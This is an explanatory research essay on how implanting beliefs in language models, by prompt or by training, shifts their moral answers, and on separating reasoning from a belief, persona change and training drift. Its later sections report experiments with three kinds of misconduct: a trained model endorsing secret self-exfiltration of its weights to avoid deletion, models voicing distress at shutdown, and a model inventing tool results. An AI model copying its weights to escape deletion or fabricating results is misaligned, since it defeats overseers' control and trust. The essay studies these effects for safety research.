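# Telling belief-driven moral change from persona change in language models

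## What a belief implant is and why its moral effects are ambiguous

A belief implant is an intervention, by prompt or by training, meant to make a language model treat a claim as true. Researchers have done this with checkable claims, such as a false temperature for baking cakes. The same techniques could install a philosophical claim that can bear on moral questions, such as that nobody has free will. A moral shift is any difference between the model's moral answers before and after the implant.

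We cannot tell from the answers alone what caused the shift. The model may have worked out what the new claim implies, or it may have started to write like the sort of person who believes the claim. The training may also have changed the model's behaviour in a way unrelated to the claim. Few experimenters have implanted a metaphysical claim in a model and then measured its moral answers, so much of the evidence comes from related cases, including psychology experiments on people.

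### Models, prompts and personas

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns to continue books, news articles, code and forum threads. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. To make a chat assistant, developers fine-tune the model on dialogues and reinforce the replies they prefer. A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation. It doesn't change the weights, and it affects the model only while it is present. As a model processes a text, it computes, layer by layer, long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, which researchers can read or alter.

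To predict human writing well, a model has to keep track of the people in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and believes. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model learns to simulate this way personas, and they argue that the assistant users talk to is also a persona, refined by later training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. By this definition, a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, since their values stay the same.

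A persona shift is a change in which character the model speaks as, and the new character's other traits come along with it. On the account that Marks and colleagues defend, training a model to give some answer makes its assistant more like whoever would give that answer. One of their examples has no moral content at all. After training on archaic names for birds, a model stated that the United States has 38 states. Nothing about bird names implies a number of states, but a nineteenth-century writer would plausibly have got both from the same period. (Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account covers.)

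### What makes a belief metaphysical

A belief is metaphysical when it concerns what reality fundamentally contains or how it works, at a level that ordinary observation does not settle. Baking a few cakes can show that a recipe's temperature is wrong, but no comparable check exists for the claim that nobody has free will. In the text at The Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*, the philosopher Galen Strawson places the topic of free will in metaphysics and ethics as much as in the philosophy of mind. Other metaphysical beliefs include moral realism (the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them), the belief that people survive the death of their bodies, and the belief that some AI systems are conscious, meaning that they have experiences.

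None of these is a moral rule, yet each can change how a moral rule applies. Someone who expects an afterlife may weigh a death differently, and someone who thinks an AI system is conscious may think it wrong to switch it off. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown, which the training text never mentioned.

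Techniques that work for implanting facts may not work for metaphysical beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts and found that plausible ones took hold much better than absurd ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They note that they did not test normative beliefs or large interconnected systems of belief. The denial of free will might be plausible enough to implant easily, because serious authors have defended it and their arguments will be in a model's training data. It might also be hard to implant, because so much ordinary talk about choice and blame assumes that people have free will.

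### The working sense of "belief"

As a working definition, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, reasons from it on questions that do not mention it, and defends it when challenged. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, use nearly the same test: whether the model endorses a proposition, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. They add that their argument does not require settling whether language models have beliefs.

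Whether language models have beliefs is an open question. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, calls it a subject of debate and in practice relies on whether a model answers related questions consistently. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews the main philosophical theories of belief and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents to have beliefs. The least demanding theories define belief in terms of dispositions. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Other theories also require the right kind of internal representation, or conscious experience.

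Some evidence suggests that the word "belief" is useful even if we set aside the philosophical question of whether models really have beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, one of which was screening patients for kidney disease. For each case, they used some of a model's answers to estimate a single number, which they interpreted as its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict its other answers. The predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. The questions all had a correct yes-or-no answer, so the result may not carry over to beliefs about free will.

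A model can also meet one part of the working sense without meeting another. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but then correctly marked it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. They therefore measure belief depth, the extent to which a model uses an implanted claim in related reasoning, maintains it under challenge, and represents it in its activations as it represents real knowledge.

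A test of whether an implanted belief survives challenge needs a baseline, because models sometimes abandon even facts they know well. In some of Sokol and colleagues' conversations, models including DeepSeek Chat and Claude Sonnet 3.7 first defended 2 + 2 = 4 but later withdrew it, after the questioner used their own concessions about certainty against them. Newer models resisted for longer, though not in every case. A model that abandons its denial of free will under skilled questioning may therefore have held that belief at least as firmly as it holds basic arithmetic.

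Moral shifts also raise the question of who or what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder mention several candidates, including the underlying model, a single conversation with it, and the model while it speaks as a particular persona. Marks and colleagues think it risky to ascribe beliefs to the model itself but sensible to ascribe them to the assistant character, much as a reader ascribes beliefs to David and Linda. If they are right, a character holds the new moral opinion in both kinds of change. In a belief-mediated change, the same character adopts the opinion and draws consequences from it, whereas in a persona shift a different character takes over and the opinion is one of many differences.

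### A milder sentence and its possible causes

Suppose someone asks a model to act as a juror before and after implanting the belief that nobody has free will. The case comes from *Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014), which gave it to human subjects. A man has beaten another man to death. He will go through a two-year treatment that is almost certain to reform him, and the prosecution and defence agree that holding him any longer would deter nobody. When asked how many further years he should serve, the model recommends about ten before the implant and about five afterwards.

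One explanation is that the model has followed an argument about desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out its parts. People have basic desert of blame if they deserve it just because they knowingly did wrong, regardless of the blame's consequences. Basic desert requires a kind of control over one's actions that many philosophers define as free will, so if nobody has free will, nobody has basic desert. Retributive punishment, which makes people suffer because they deserve it, then loses its justification. A court may still detain someone to protect others, to deter or to reform, because those reasons don't depend on basic desert. The description of the juror's case rules them out, so the sentence is almost entirely retributive and the argument counts against it.

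How much the answer should change depends on what the model accepted beforehand. If a model had always justified punishment by its effects, it has no belief in retribution to give up, so its answer should stay the same. The wording of the implant also matters. Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, so a model that accepts determinism and leans towards compatibilism has no reason to change the sentence.

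Imitation would also lead a model to recommend the same five years. A model that has read a lot by and about people who deny free will may associate the denial with a type of person, such as a secular, scientifically minded reformer who dislikes prisons. Once it speaks as that character, it recommends what the character would, and it need not use the argument about desert at all. Surveys give some support for such associations. Shariff and colleagues note that belief in free will tends to go with religiosity and with the belief that the world is just. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, surveyed 8,917 people and found that firmer believers in free will judged petty wrongdoers more deserving of punishment. But within countries, the importance people gave to religion predicted punitiveness more strongly than free-will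 belief did (standardised coefficients of 0.18 and 0.11). A model could learn to group these attitudes together from human writing without connecting free will to desert.

The last candidate is fine-tuning drift, a change in behaviour caused by further training regardless of the claims in the training text. Perhaps the documents had a gentle, reflective tone, or perhaps the extra training made the model less willing to say anything harsh. In either case, the model would have become milder about everything, including late trains and bad poetry, so the five-year sentence would not be evidence that a belief about free will had changed its moral judgement.

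The human experiments behind this example have a similar difficulty. Shariff and colleagues had 46 students read either a passage by Francis Crick that rejects free will or a neutral one. The Crick readers recommended sentences of about five years, compared with about ten for the others. In a separate survey of 244 Americans, belief in free will correlated with support for retribution but not with support for punishment that aims at good effects, as the argument about desert would lead us to expect. However, the sentencing sample was small, and later work has given this line of research less support. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, pooled 145 experiments. They confirmed that such texts lower belief in free will, but found no clear evidence either for or against effects on behaviour and attitudes in general. One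 of the failed replications they cite found no change in blame or punishment. The texts also weakened belief in dualism (the view that mind and body are separate) and strengthened fatalism, so even in people an implant changes more than the belief it targets.

### Why the cause matters

The candidate causes lead to similar answers about the reformed killer because that case leaves little room for variation. They should lead to different answers on other questions. The table lists the predicted, not measured, answers for each cause in a model that started with some retributive convictions.

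| New question | Reasoning from the belief | Speaking as a lenient determinist | General softening from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long to hold a man who will very probably kill again | About as long as before, to protect others | Probably less | Less |
| Whether a rescuer truly deserves praise | Less inclined to say yes, since basic desert of praise goes too | Depends on the character | As before, or more inclined |
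| Whether religious schooling is a good thing | As before | Less favourable, if the character is secular | As before, or vaguer |
| What grade a weak essay should get | As before | Probably as before | Higher |

A developer who dislikes the five-year answer also needs to know what caused it. If the model reasoned its way to that answer, the developer has a philosophical choice between withdrawing the claim, supplying the compatibilist's reply, and accepting the conclusion. Training the model to give longer prison sentences would leave the belief in place and only suppress one of its consequences.

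A developer can try to counter a persona shift by changing what the training text suggests about the speaker. Marks and colleagues describe one way to do this, called inoculation prompting, for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples such as insecure code. When the same examples include a user's explicit request for insecure code, the broad change does not appear. They think this is because writing such code is no longer a sign of malice. By analogy, a developer could spread the denial of free will across many kinds of author, including stern prosecutors, so that it no longer suggests a single type of person. This extrapolates from experiments on code to a metaphysical belief.

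Drift calls for a different training recipe. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. Without precautions, the model brought up the implanted fact on unrelated questions. To prevent this, they put a marker in front of each generated document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. A developer whose model has become more lenient about everything could start with similar adjustments, since rewriting the claim about free will would not help.

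## Three ways an implant can change a moral answer

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second. For a belief implant, three chains of arrows lead to the moral answer:

- implant → belief → moral answer
- implant → persona → moral answer
- implant → drift → moral answer

A prompt-only implant has no drift chain because it doesn't change the weights. Two more arrows connect belief and persona, one in each direction. A new persona can bring a new belief, since characters come with beliefs, and a new belief can make a certain kind of character more likely to speak. These two arrows are the main reason the routes are hard to tell apart.

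### The part of the shift that goes through the belief

In statistics, a mediator is a variable that lies between a cause and its effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains why indirect effects, those that pass through a mediator, are hard to define. We can isolate a direct effect by holding every intermediate variable constant, but in general we can't isolate an indirect effect by holding variables constant. The usual solution is to imagine that the treatment is given but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without it.

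Write Y(1, B₁) for the implanted model's answer and Y(0, B₀) for the original model's answer. Y(1, B₀) is the answer of a model that the implant has changed in every way except that its belief about free will is still the old one. The total shift then splits into two parts:

Y(1, B₁) − Y(0, B₀) = [Y(1, B₁) − Y(1, B₀)] + [Y(1, B₀) − Y(0, B₀)]

The first bracket is the belief-mediated part, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the natural indirect effect. The second is the implant's effect by other routes. In the juror example, the recommended sentence fell from ten years to five. If we could restore the old belief and the model then recommended eight years, the belief would account for three of the five years' reduction, or 60 per cent.

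The textbook also gives the reverse definition, in which the original model receives only the new belief. Suppose this model recommends nine years. The belief then accounts for only one year of the five. Both results can be true, because the implant may also have made a character who likes to apply philosophy to sentencing more likely, and the belief might matter much more to that character. Putting the old belief back is better for explaining a shift that has already happened, because it starts from the model that showed the shift.

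Nobody can observe Y(1, B₀) in a person, because each person either receives the treatment or does not. Researchers can get closer with a language model by running it repeatedly and copying activations between runs. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes this technique, known as activation patching. Researchers run the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, then rerun the corrupted prompt with one component's activations restored from the normal run. The resulting change in the output is that component's indirect effect. For a belief implant, they would copy activations from the original model into the implanted one. This only works if they know which activations carry the belief about free will and nothing else. A patch that also restored the old persona would make the belief look more important than it was.

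Even a successful analysis may not yield percentages that add up to 100. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers steered a model towards high confidence, which made it abstain less often. They attributed 67.1 per cent of the effect to changes in the model's confidence in the available answers, and 26.2 per cent to changes in how it turned confidence into a decision. But these two indirect effects and the remaining direct effect (−0.55, −0.22 and −0.32) add up to −1.09, while the total effect was −0.82, because the statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome is nonlinear. Many moral questions also have yes-or-no answers, so we should treat any "share due to the belief" as approximate.

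### Personas as a mixture

A model that can write as many characters need not settle on one of them. We can write the probability of an answer as a sum over the characters:

P(answer) = Σ P(character) × P(answer | character)

The bar means "given", and Σ means we add up the products for all characters. Suppose only two characters matter, a conventional juror who recommends a sentence of ten years or more 80 per cent of the time and a lenient determinist who does so 20 per cent of the time. Before the implant, the conventional juror has a probability of 0.9 and the determinist 0.1, so the chance of a long sentence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the implant lowers the conventional juror's probability to 0.4, the chance falls to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, although each character still recommends long sentences as often as before.

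The same 0.44 could also arise if the probabilities of the characters stayed the same but the conventional juror, now convinced that nobody deserves punishment, recommended a long sentence only 47 per cent of the time. A persona shift changes P(character), while a belief-mediated change affects P(answer | character). Drift may also affect P(answer | character), by making every character milder, so ruling out a persona shift would not show that the belief was responsible.

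Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, use a continuous version of this formula to explain why one persona prompt, describing an accountable professional, helped a model on some tasks and hurt it on others. They assume that the prompt affects the output only by selecting a persona state. This is reasonable for their purpose, but for belief implants it would decide in advance whether a change came from a belief or a persona. If every difference in outlook makes a different character, then a juror whom Francis Crick has just persuaded is a new character, and every belief-mediated change is a persona shift by definition.

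The formula is useful here only if a character can change its mind and still be the same character. Minder and colleagues allow for this by saying that persona and situation together predict behaviour. On their account, someone who receives new information can act differently without acquiring a new persona.

### The persona selection model

The mixture formula doesn't explain where the probabilities of the characters come from. The persona selection model, a theory that Marks and colleagues set out, supplies an answer. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas. Further training then acts as evidence about which persona the assistant has. Each training example raises the probability of characters who would have written it and lowers the probability of characters who would not:

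P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(example | character)

Suppose the odds start at nine to one in favor of the conventional juror over the lenient determinist. If the determinist is nine times as likely as the juror to write that nobody chooses freely, one such sentence makes the odds even. Actual fine-tuning is less orderly. Marks and colleagues discuss the strict view that fine-tuning is Bayesian updating of this kind, and they think it is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

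An implant should therefore also give the model traits of people who tend to assert its claim, and the size of this effect should depend on the implant's form. Dialogues in which the assistant denies free will are direct evidence about the assistant's character. Encyclopaedia entries, court reports and letters that all presuppose there is no free will are much weaker evidence, because the assistant wrote none of them.

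Documents can still change the persona if they are about the assistant. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of "Pangolin responds in German", where Pangolin is an AI assistant. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this. An implanted claim that AI systems are conscious is similar because it also describes the assistant. The claim that nobody has free will describes everyone, so on this theory it should provide less evidence about which character the assistant is.

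The theory also predicts that context will still matter, because training leaves a distribution over personas and a prompt can change it again. When a prompt calls for a very different character, a persona shift should weaken, while a belief that many characters share should persist better.

Marks and colleagues also report an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message announcing a coin flip that would decide which of two tasks the assistant must do. When heads meant a task the model preferred and tails meant a harmful one, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model behind it typically treated the outcomes as about equally likely. The assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle how much lies outside the persona,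 but the results do suggest that a change produced by training the assistant may also affect text outside the assistant's own lines.

### Whether belief and persona are really separate

So far we have assumed that beliefs and personas can vary independently. In fiction they clearly can. If Linda learns that David wants the job she is applying for, she will stop asking him for a reference, but she will still be Linda. Personas can also change in ways that no belief implies, as with the archaic bird names. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) finds that a role-playing model can assert a claim with little change in what it represents as true.

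Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give more detailed evidence for separate mechanisms in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They implanted beliefs about the self, such as being incapable or unlovable, rather than metaphysical beliefs. They trained each of ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from the viewpoint of someone who held one of these beliefs. They then asked each model about things the training had not covered, including how it would explain an event and what it would remember. The model answered each question by choosing among six replies, one for each belief in the study.

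If the models had learned only a gloomy or cheerful tone, all the negative or all the positive beliefs should have risen together. Instead, the trained belief rose most in five cases out of six. Models chose it on 31 to 41 per cent of questions, up from 17 per cent. Among replies with the right tone, 46 to 52 per cent matched the trained belief, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. The models also kept between 44 and 88 per cent of the shift when their role changed, either with no system prompt or with one that simply asked for a helpful assistant.

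The content of the belief therefore influenced what changed. But a person who feels incapable is also a recognisable type of character, and one result is better explained by the model taking on that character. When Wu and colleagues corrected for how much one model favoured each reply after a neutral opening, the shift fell to 6.1 percentage points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. This means the model's preference for certain replies depended little on the situation. We would expect the situation to matter more if the model had been applying the belief as a premise.

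Personas contain beliefs, so belief change and persona change may work through a single mechanism. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, describe a persona as a context-dependent configuration of a model's beliefs on top of a broader worldview. If they are right, changing one belief changes the persona a little, and a persona shift is a change in many beliefs at once. They gave eight models a 42-question survey about reality, human nature and values. Telling a model it was a philosopher moved its answers towards a spiritualist view of what exists, and telling it it was a tax accountant moved them towards hierarchical authority, although neither prompt mentioned these subjects.

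A role can bring metaphysical positions with it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tried the reverse, stating a worldview without assigning a role. Their 171-word prompt set out four contemplative principles, among them non-duality and boundless care. It moved more than half of the survey positions, with shifts towards determinism and away from the view that humans are inclined to evil. The prompt also changed behaviour. Several models responded safely to harmful requests more often, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones.

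These results fit both accounts, since positions might move together because one implies another or because they tend to belong to the same kind of person. Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking worldviews to safety is correlational. They write that establishing causation would require shifting worldviews while holding personas fixed, which may be difficult if personas depend on worldviews. That difficulty is also an obstacle to measuring how much of a moral shift is mediated by beliefs.

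Pretraining is another reason to expect overlap. A sentence denying free will is evidence about the world and about its author, and a model trained to predict the next sentence benefits from using both. However, a capable model could also learn from human writing that a person can change one belief and little else. For example, novels describe priests who lose their faith but keep the same temperament, and philosophers who agree about free will disagree about prisons.

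The dispute also has a philosophical version, about whether a model that has changed persona has changed its mind or been replaced. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider one view on which the mind is the model running in a single conversation, so it could change persona and remain the same mind. They also consider views that tie the mind to a persona, so that a large enough change would bring a different mind. We don't have to choose between these views to investigate moral shifts.

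### When the implant selects a character who reasons

The two routes can also combine. Suppose an implant makes the lenient determinist more likely to speak, and this character then recommends five years because he has worked through the argument about desert. Restoring either the old belief or the conventional juror alone would return the recommendation to ten years, so belief and persona would each appear to account for 100 per cent of the shift.

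Putting the belief back would therefore show that the belief was necessary, but not that the persona had stayed the same. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) discusses this general problem as exposure-induced confounding, where the treatment changes something (here, the persona) that affects both the mediator and the outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) gives a case in which the natural direct effect cannot be defined because it is unclear whether the effect begins before or after another variable. The instruction to "leave all else as the implant left it" can be ambiguous in the same way if the old belief would never have produced the new persona.

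A moral shift is entailment-tracking if it follows what the belief implies, given the model's existing norms, and stereotype-tracking if it follows what people think typical holders of the belief are like. A combined shift should do both, so the model's answers about punishment should follow the desert argument, and the character's other opinions should appear on questions that the argument doesn't address. These tests don't depend on language models storing beliefs and personas in separate mechanisms, which nobody has yet shown.

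Researchers can find out what the belief implies for a particular model by telling the unmodified model to suppose that nobody has free will, then asking it the moral questions. Its answers are the conditional baseline. To get the stereotype, they can ask the same model how a typical denier of free will would answer. Both sets of answers should come from the model under test, in wording close to the main experiment. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how single attributes in a persona prompt, such as tolerance for risk, changed a model's answers. When they reworded the prompts, patterns fitted to the old wording predicted the new answers less well than patterns fitted to the new wording, in all six models they tested.

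The predictions below assume that only one route is at work and that the model started with some retributive convictions. Real implants may combine routes. The drift column also assumes that researchers installed the belief by training.

| Test | Through the belief | Through the persona | Persona who then reasons | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim in a prompt instead of training it in | Similar shift, if the model accepts the claim | Depends on what the prompt suggests about the speaker | Depends on the speaker | No shift |
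| Control implant: the same kind and amount of training on an irrelevant claim | No shift | No shift, unless the text suggests a similar character | As for the persona | Similar shift |
| Ask about traits the belief does not imply, such as hostility or religious attitudes | No change | The character's traits appear together | The character's traits appear together | General change in tone or quality |
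| Suppress a persona latent, a direction in the activations that becomes active when a certain kind of character speaks | Shift remains | Shift shrinks | Shift shrinks | Shift remains |
| Use a truth probe, a classifier that reads from activations whether the model represents a statement as true | Claim reads as true | Claim may still read as false | Claim may read as true | No change for the claim |
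| Ask questions on which the implication and the stereotype disagree | Follows the implication | Follows the stereotype | Follows the implication on desert and the stereotype elsewhere | Follows neither |
| Alter the step in the written reasoning that uses the claim | Answer changes | Answer stays | Answer changes | No such step to alter |
| Withdraw the belief and leave the rest in place | Shift disappears | Shift remains | Lower sentence disappears, other traits remain | Shift remains |

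## Stating a belief in the prompt and training it into the weights

Instead of training the model, researchers could state in a prompt that nobody has free will and then ask about the reformed killer. This would avoid fine-tuning drift, but the model may go along with a claim in its prompt without treating it as true. Most of the evidence on this comes from implanted facts. In one experiment closer to our subject, a researcher implanted a claim about the moral status of AI systems and then asked moral questions.

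### From a description to a trained model

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, which Slocum and colleagues call the universe context. For their false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, the description included an invented discoverer, an invented analysis of 14 million trades and a brain-based explanation. Such details make the claim easier to accept. They also settle questions that a single sentence would leave open. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can specify whether a year is still the same length.

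A language model then writes the documents. It lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, comes up with specific documents of each type, and then drafts, criticises and revises each one. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), for roughly 80 dollars.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model made by Meta, to predict the text of the documents, as in pretraining, but not the marker at the start of each one. The model could therefore learn the claim but also learn to bring it up unasked mainly after that marker.

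They varied the documents to find out what made the method work. The belief usually appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. It was stronger when the documents agreed with the description and stated the claim directly, but how realistic they looked made little difference. A model trained on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but it applied the claim much less when reasoning about related matters. Drawing a moral conclusion from a metaphysical claim also requires applying it indirectly, so a model trained on paraphrases could assert the claim without changing its moral answers.

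Belief was equally strong whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. A developer may therefore be able to spread the denial of free will across many kinds of author, as suggested earlier, without weakening belief in it. However, replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some measures.

A universe context for a metaphysical claim can easily include the claim's moral implications, a problem that doesn't arise with cake temperatures. For example, a description of a world without free will would naturally mention its courts. If it says that judges have given up retribution, the model is trained on that moral conclusion along with the belief. If the model then recommends a shorter prison sentence, this shows only that it learned what it read. To test whether a model draws the conclusion itself, the description should cover the arguments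 about free will and leave out punishment, blame and praise.

### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues compared belief depth under SDF with belief depth under two methods that need fewer resources, prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts per fact and kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights to replace one stored association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F for baking cakes.

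To see how widely a model used the claim about cakes, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, a task that depends on baking temperature even though the prompt didn't ask about it. They also asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries and had it estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate requires several steps of reasoning because it depends on how quickly ovens wear out, which depends on how hot they run. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the implanted claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. Prompting and SDF both did well on these questions, while direct editing did poorly.

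Under pressure, prompted models often gave the claim up, while SDF models mostly kept it. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns, and SDF models sometimes tried to persuade this opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference, as a version of Qwen3-32B trained with SDF rarely changed sides while reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens.

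A truth probe would not have shown this difference, because standard probes classify most claims implanted by either prompting or SDF as true.

SDF still did worse on absurd claims such as the inverse cube law, and Slocum and colleagues could partly predict how well it would implant a claim. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions accounted for around 60 per cent of the variation in success between facts on most measures. A researcher could make the same measurement for the denial of free will before any training. The prediction might be worse for a philosophical claim, since a model trained on both sides of a debate may assign it a moderate probability for different reasons than it would an obscure fact.

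When the subject is morality, it would be better to measure a belief's depth on questions with no moral content. Drafting guidance for a parole board would be a natural task for a model that denies free will, but the draft would already be a moral answer. If we counted it as evidence of the belief, we could not then use the belief to explain it. We could instead ask the model whether the feeling of choosing freely is accurate, and keep questions about punishment for the main experiment.

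### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF requires a new training run for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a particular tag in its prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. A typical training example has a false fact inside the tag, followed by a document that treats the fact as true. The model learns to predict the document but not the tag. The training data also included true facts, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood, and ordinary requests with the original model's answers. After the model has been trained on many facts, the researchers put a new one in the tag and use the model as an ordinary chat assistant.

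The main measure, the belief rate, is stricter than agreement. An answer counts only if it relies on the fact without citing the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Those test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The rate was lower on facts from two public datasets, where it rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. The beliefs were also weaker than those from ordinary SDF when a user pushed back. In one test, after users told the model twice that it was wrong, the original model still asserted the fact in 0.6 per cent of conversations and the prompt-conditioned model in 47 per cent. Models trained on a single fact asserted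 it more often than either.

The original model's score of 0.09 shows how much an ordinary prompt depends on the model's cooperation. In another comparison, the original model acted on the fact in 30 per cent of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 per cent. In the rest of that 30 per cent, it attributed the fact to someone else. A larger trained model, Qwen3.6-27B, showed the same pattern. It acted on about 90 per cent of facts after training on 1,000 or more, but its rate without citing the prompt stayed at or below 20 per cent, so it had mostly learned to follow the tag.

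Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the smaller model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate on several tests, but they note that the model may have learned to stop mentioning its source without believing the fact more firmly. To check, they used a technique that translates activations into the words they make more likely. When the original model read a false fact in the tag, words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared. These words almost disappeared in the prompt-conditioned model, even before the extra reward. This is some evidence that the training did more than change how the model talks about its sources.

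### Teaching a model that advanced AIs are moral persons

None of these experiments tested how models answer moral questions. In 2026, a researcher on a short AI safety training programme used SDF to teach Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that advanced AI systems are moral persons. The researcher then tested how the model judged conflicts between humans and AIs.

The universe context was set in 2027. In it, an invented research group, the Machine Cognition Consortium, had assessed fourteen "long-horizon" AI systems, which keep memories and pursue tasks over long periods. Eleven met all nine of its core requirements for personhood. The Consortium based personhood on being a continuing subject that understands and pursues its own interests, and did not require consciousness.

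The claim is metaphysical because it concerns what these systems are, but it is also moral, because the description concluded that the systems' interests create genuine claims on the people who deploy them. Sympathising with an AI after this training takes a smaller inference than reducing a prison sentence after being told only that nobody has free will. The experiment is therefore close to a direct test of a metaphysical belief's moral effects, but not quite one.

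The researcher generated 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each, including news articles, reports of presidential commissions and patent claims, and trained the model on them three times, for a total of about 23 million tokens. Unlike Slocum and colleagues, the researcher did not mix in ordinary web pages. There was no true account of 2027 to compare with the implanted story, so in the tests of belief depth the model had to choose between that story and one in which the same Consortium reached the opposite conclusion. The trained model scored highly in favour of the implanted story, and so did the original model with the description in its prompt on many of the measures.

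For the first moral test, the researcher wrote a story set in early 2028 in which someone catches a long-horizon AI taking money from its user's bitcoin wallet. The AI replies that it deserved the money because the user had made it produce degrading clickbait without pay. Another model wrote 50 questions about the case, such as who was responsible, and a judge model counted the answers that sympathised with the AI rather than with the human or with neither. The original model almost never sympathised with the AI, but after training it did so in 38 per cent of its answers. When the researcher instead put the description in the original model's prompt, the share was much higher still.

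The second test used Petri, a tool in which one model conducts a long conversation with the model under test and another scores the result. The researcher ran seven scenarios, usually five times each, on the original and the trained model. The large changes came in the scenario about the model's views on AI welfare. The trained model called itself a moral person, although the description covered only eleven other systems. In one conversation it approved of secretly copying its own weights to another server to avoid deletion, but it rejected disabling a shutdown, which it said would undermine the operator's control.

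The model scored poorly in that scenario partly for a reason unrelated to morality. It kept citing the Consortium, which does not exist, and the judge penalised it for this. The trained model also scored badly in a scenario about documents that suggested AI systems were suffering, largely because it had started to invent the results of software tools, which looks like fine-tuning drift. Other researchers have found more general damage from implanting false claims. For example, *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a blurring of truth and falsehood in a model's activations.

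In the remaining five scenarios, the trained model behaved much like the original. In three of these, it had the chance to blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down, had to delete an AI service that had expressed a wish to continue, or had to divide a scarce resource between a human and an AI with equal needs. If training had turned the assistant into a character who puts AI interests first, we would expect its behaviour to change in at least some of these scenarios, so the lack of change is some evidence against a broad persona shift. But the belief should have affected its behaviour too, especially when dividing the resource, so these results don't favour belief-driven change either. There were also very few runs, and the scoring mainly measured bad behaviour, so it could have missed a milder change in moral judgement.

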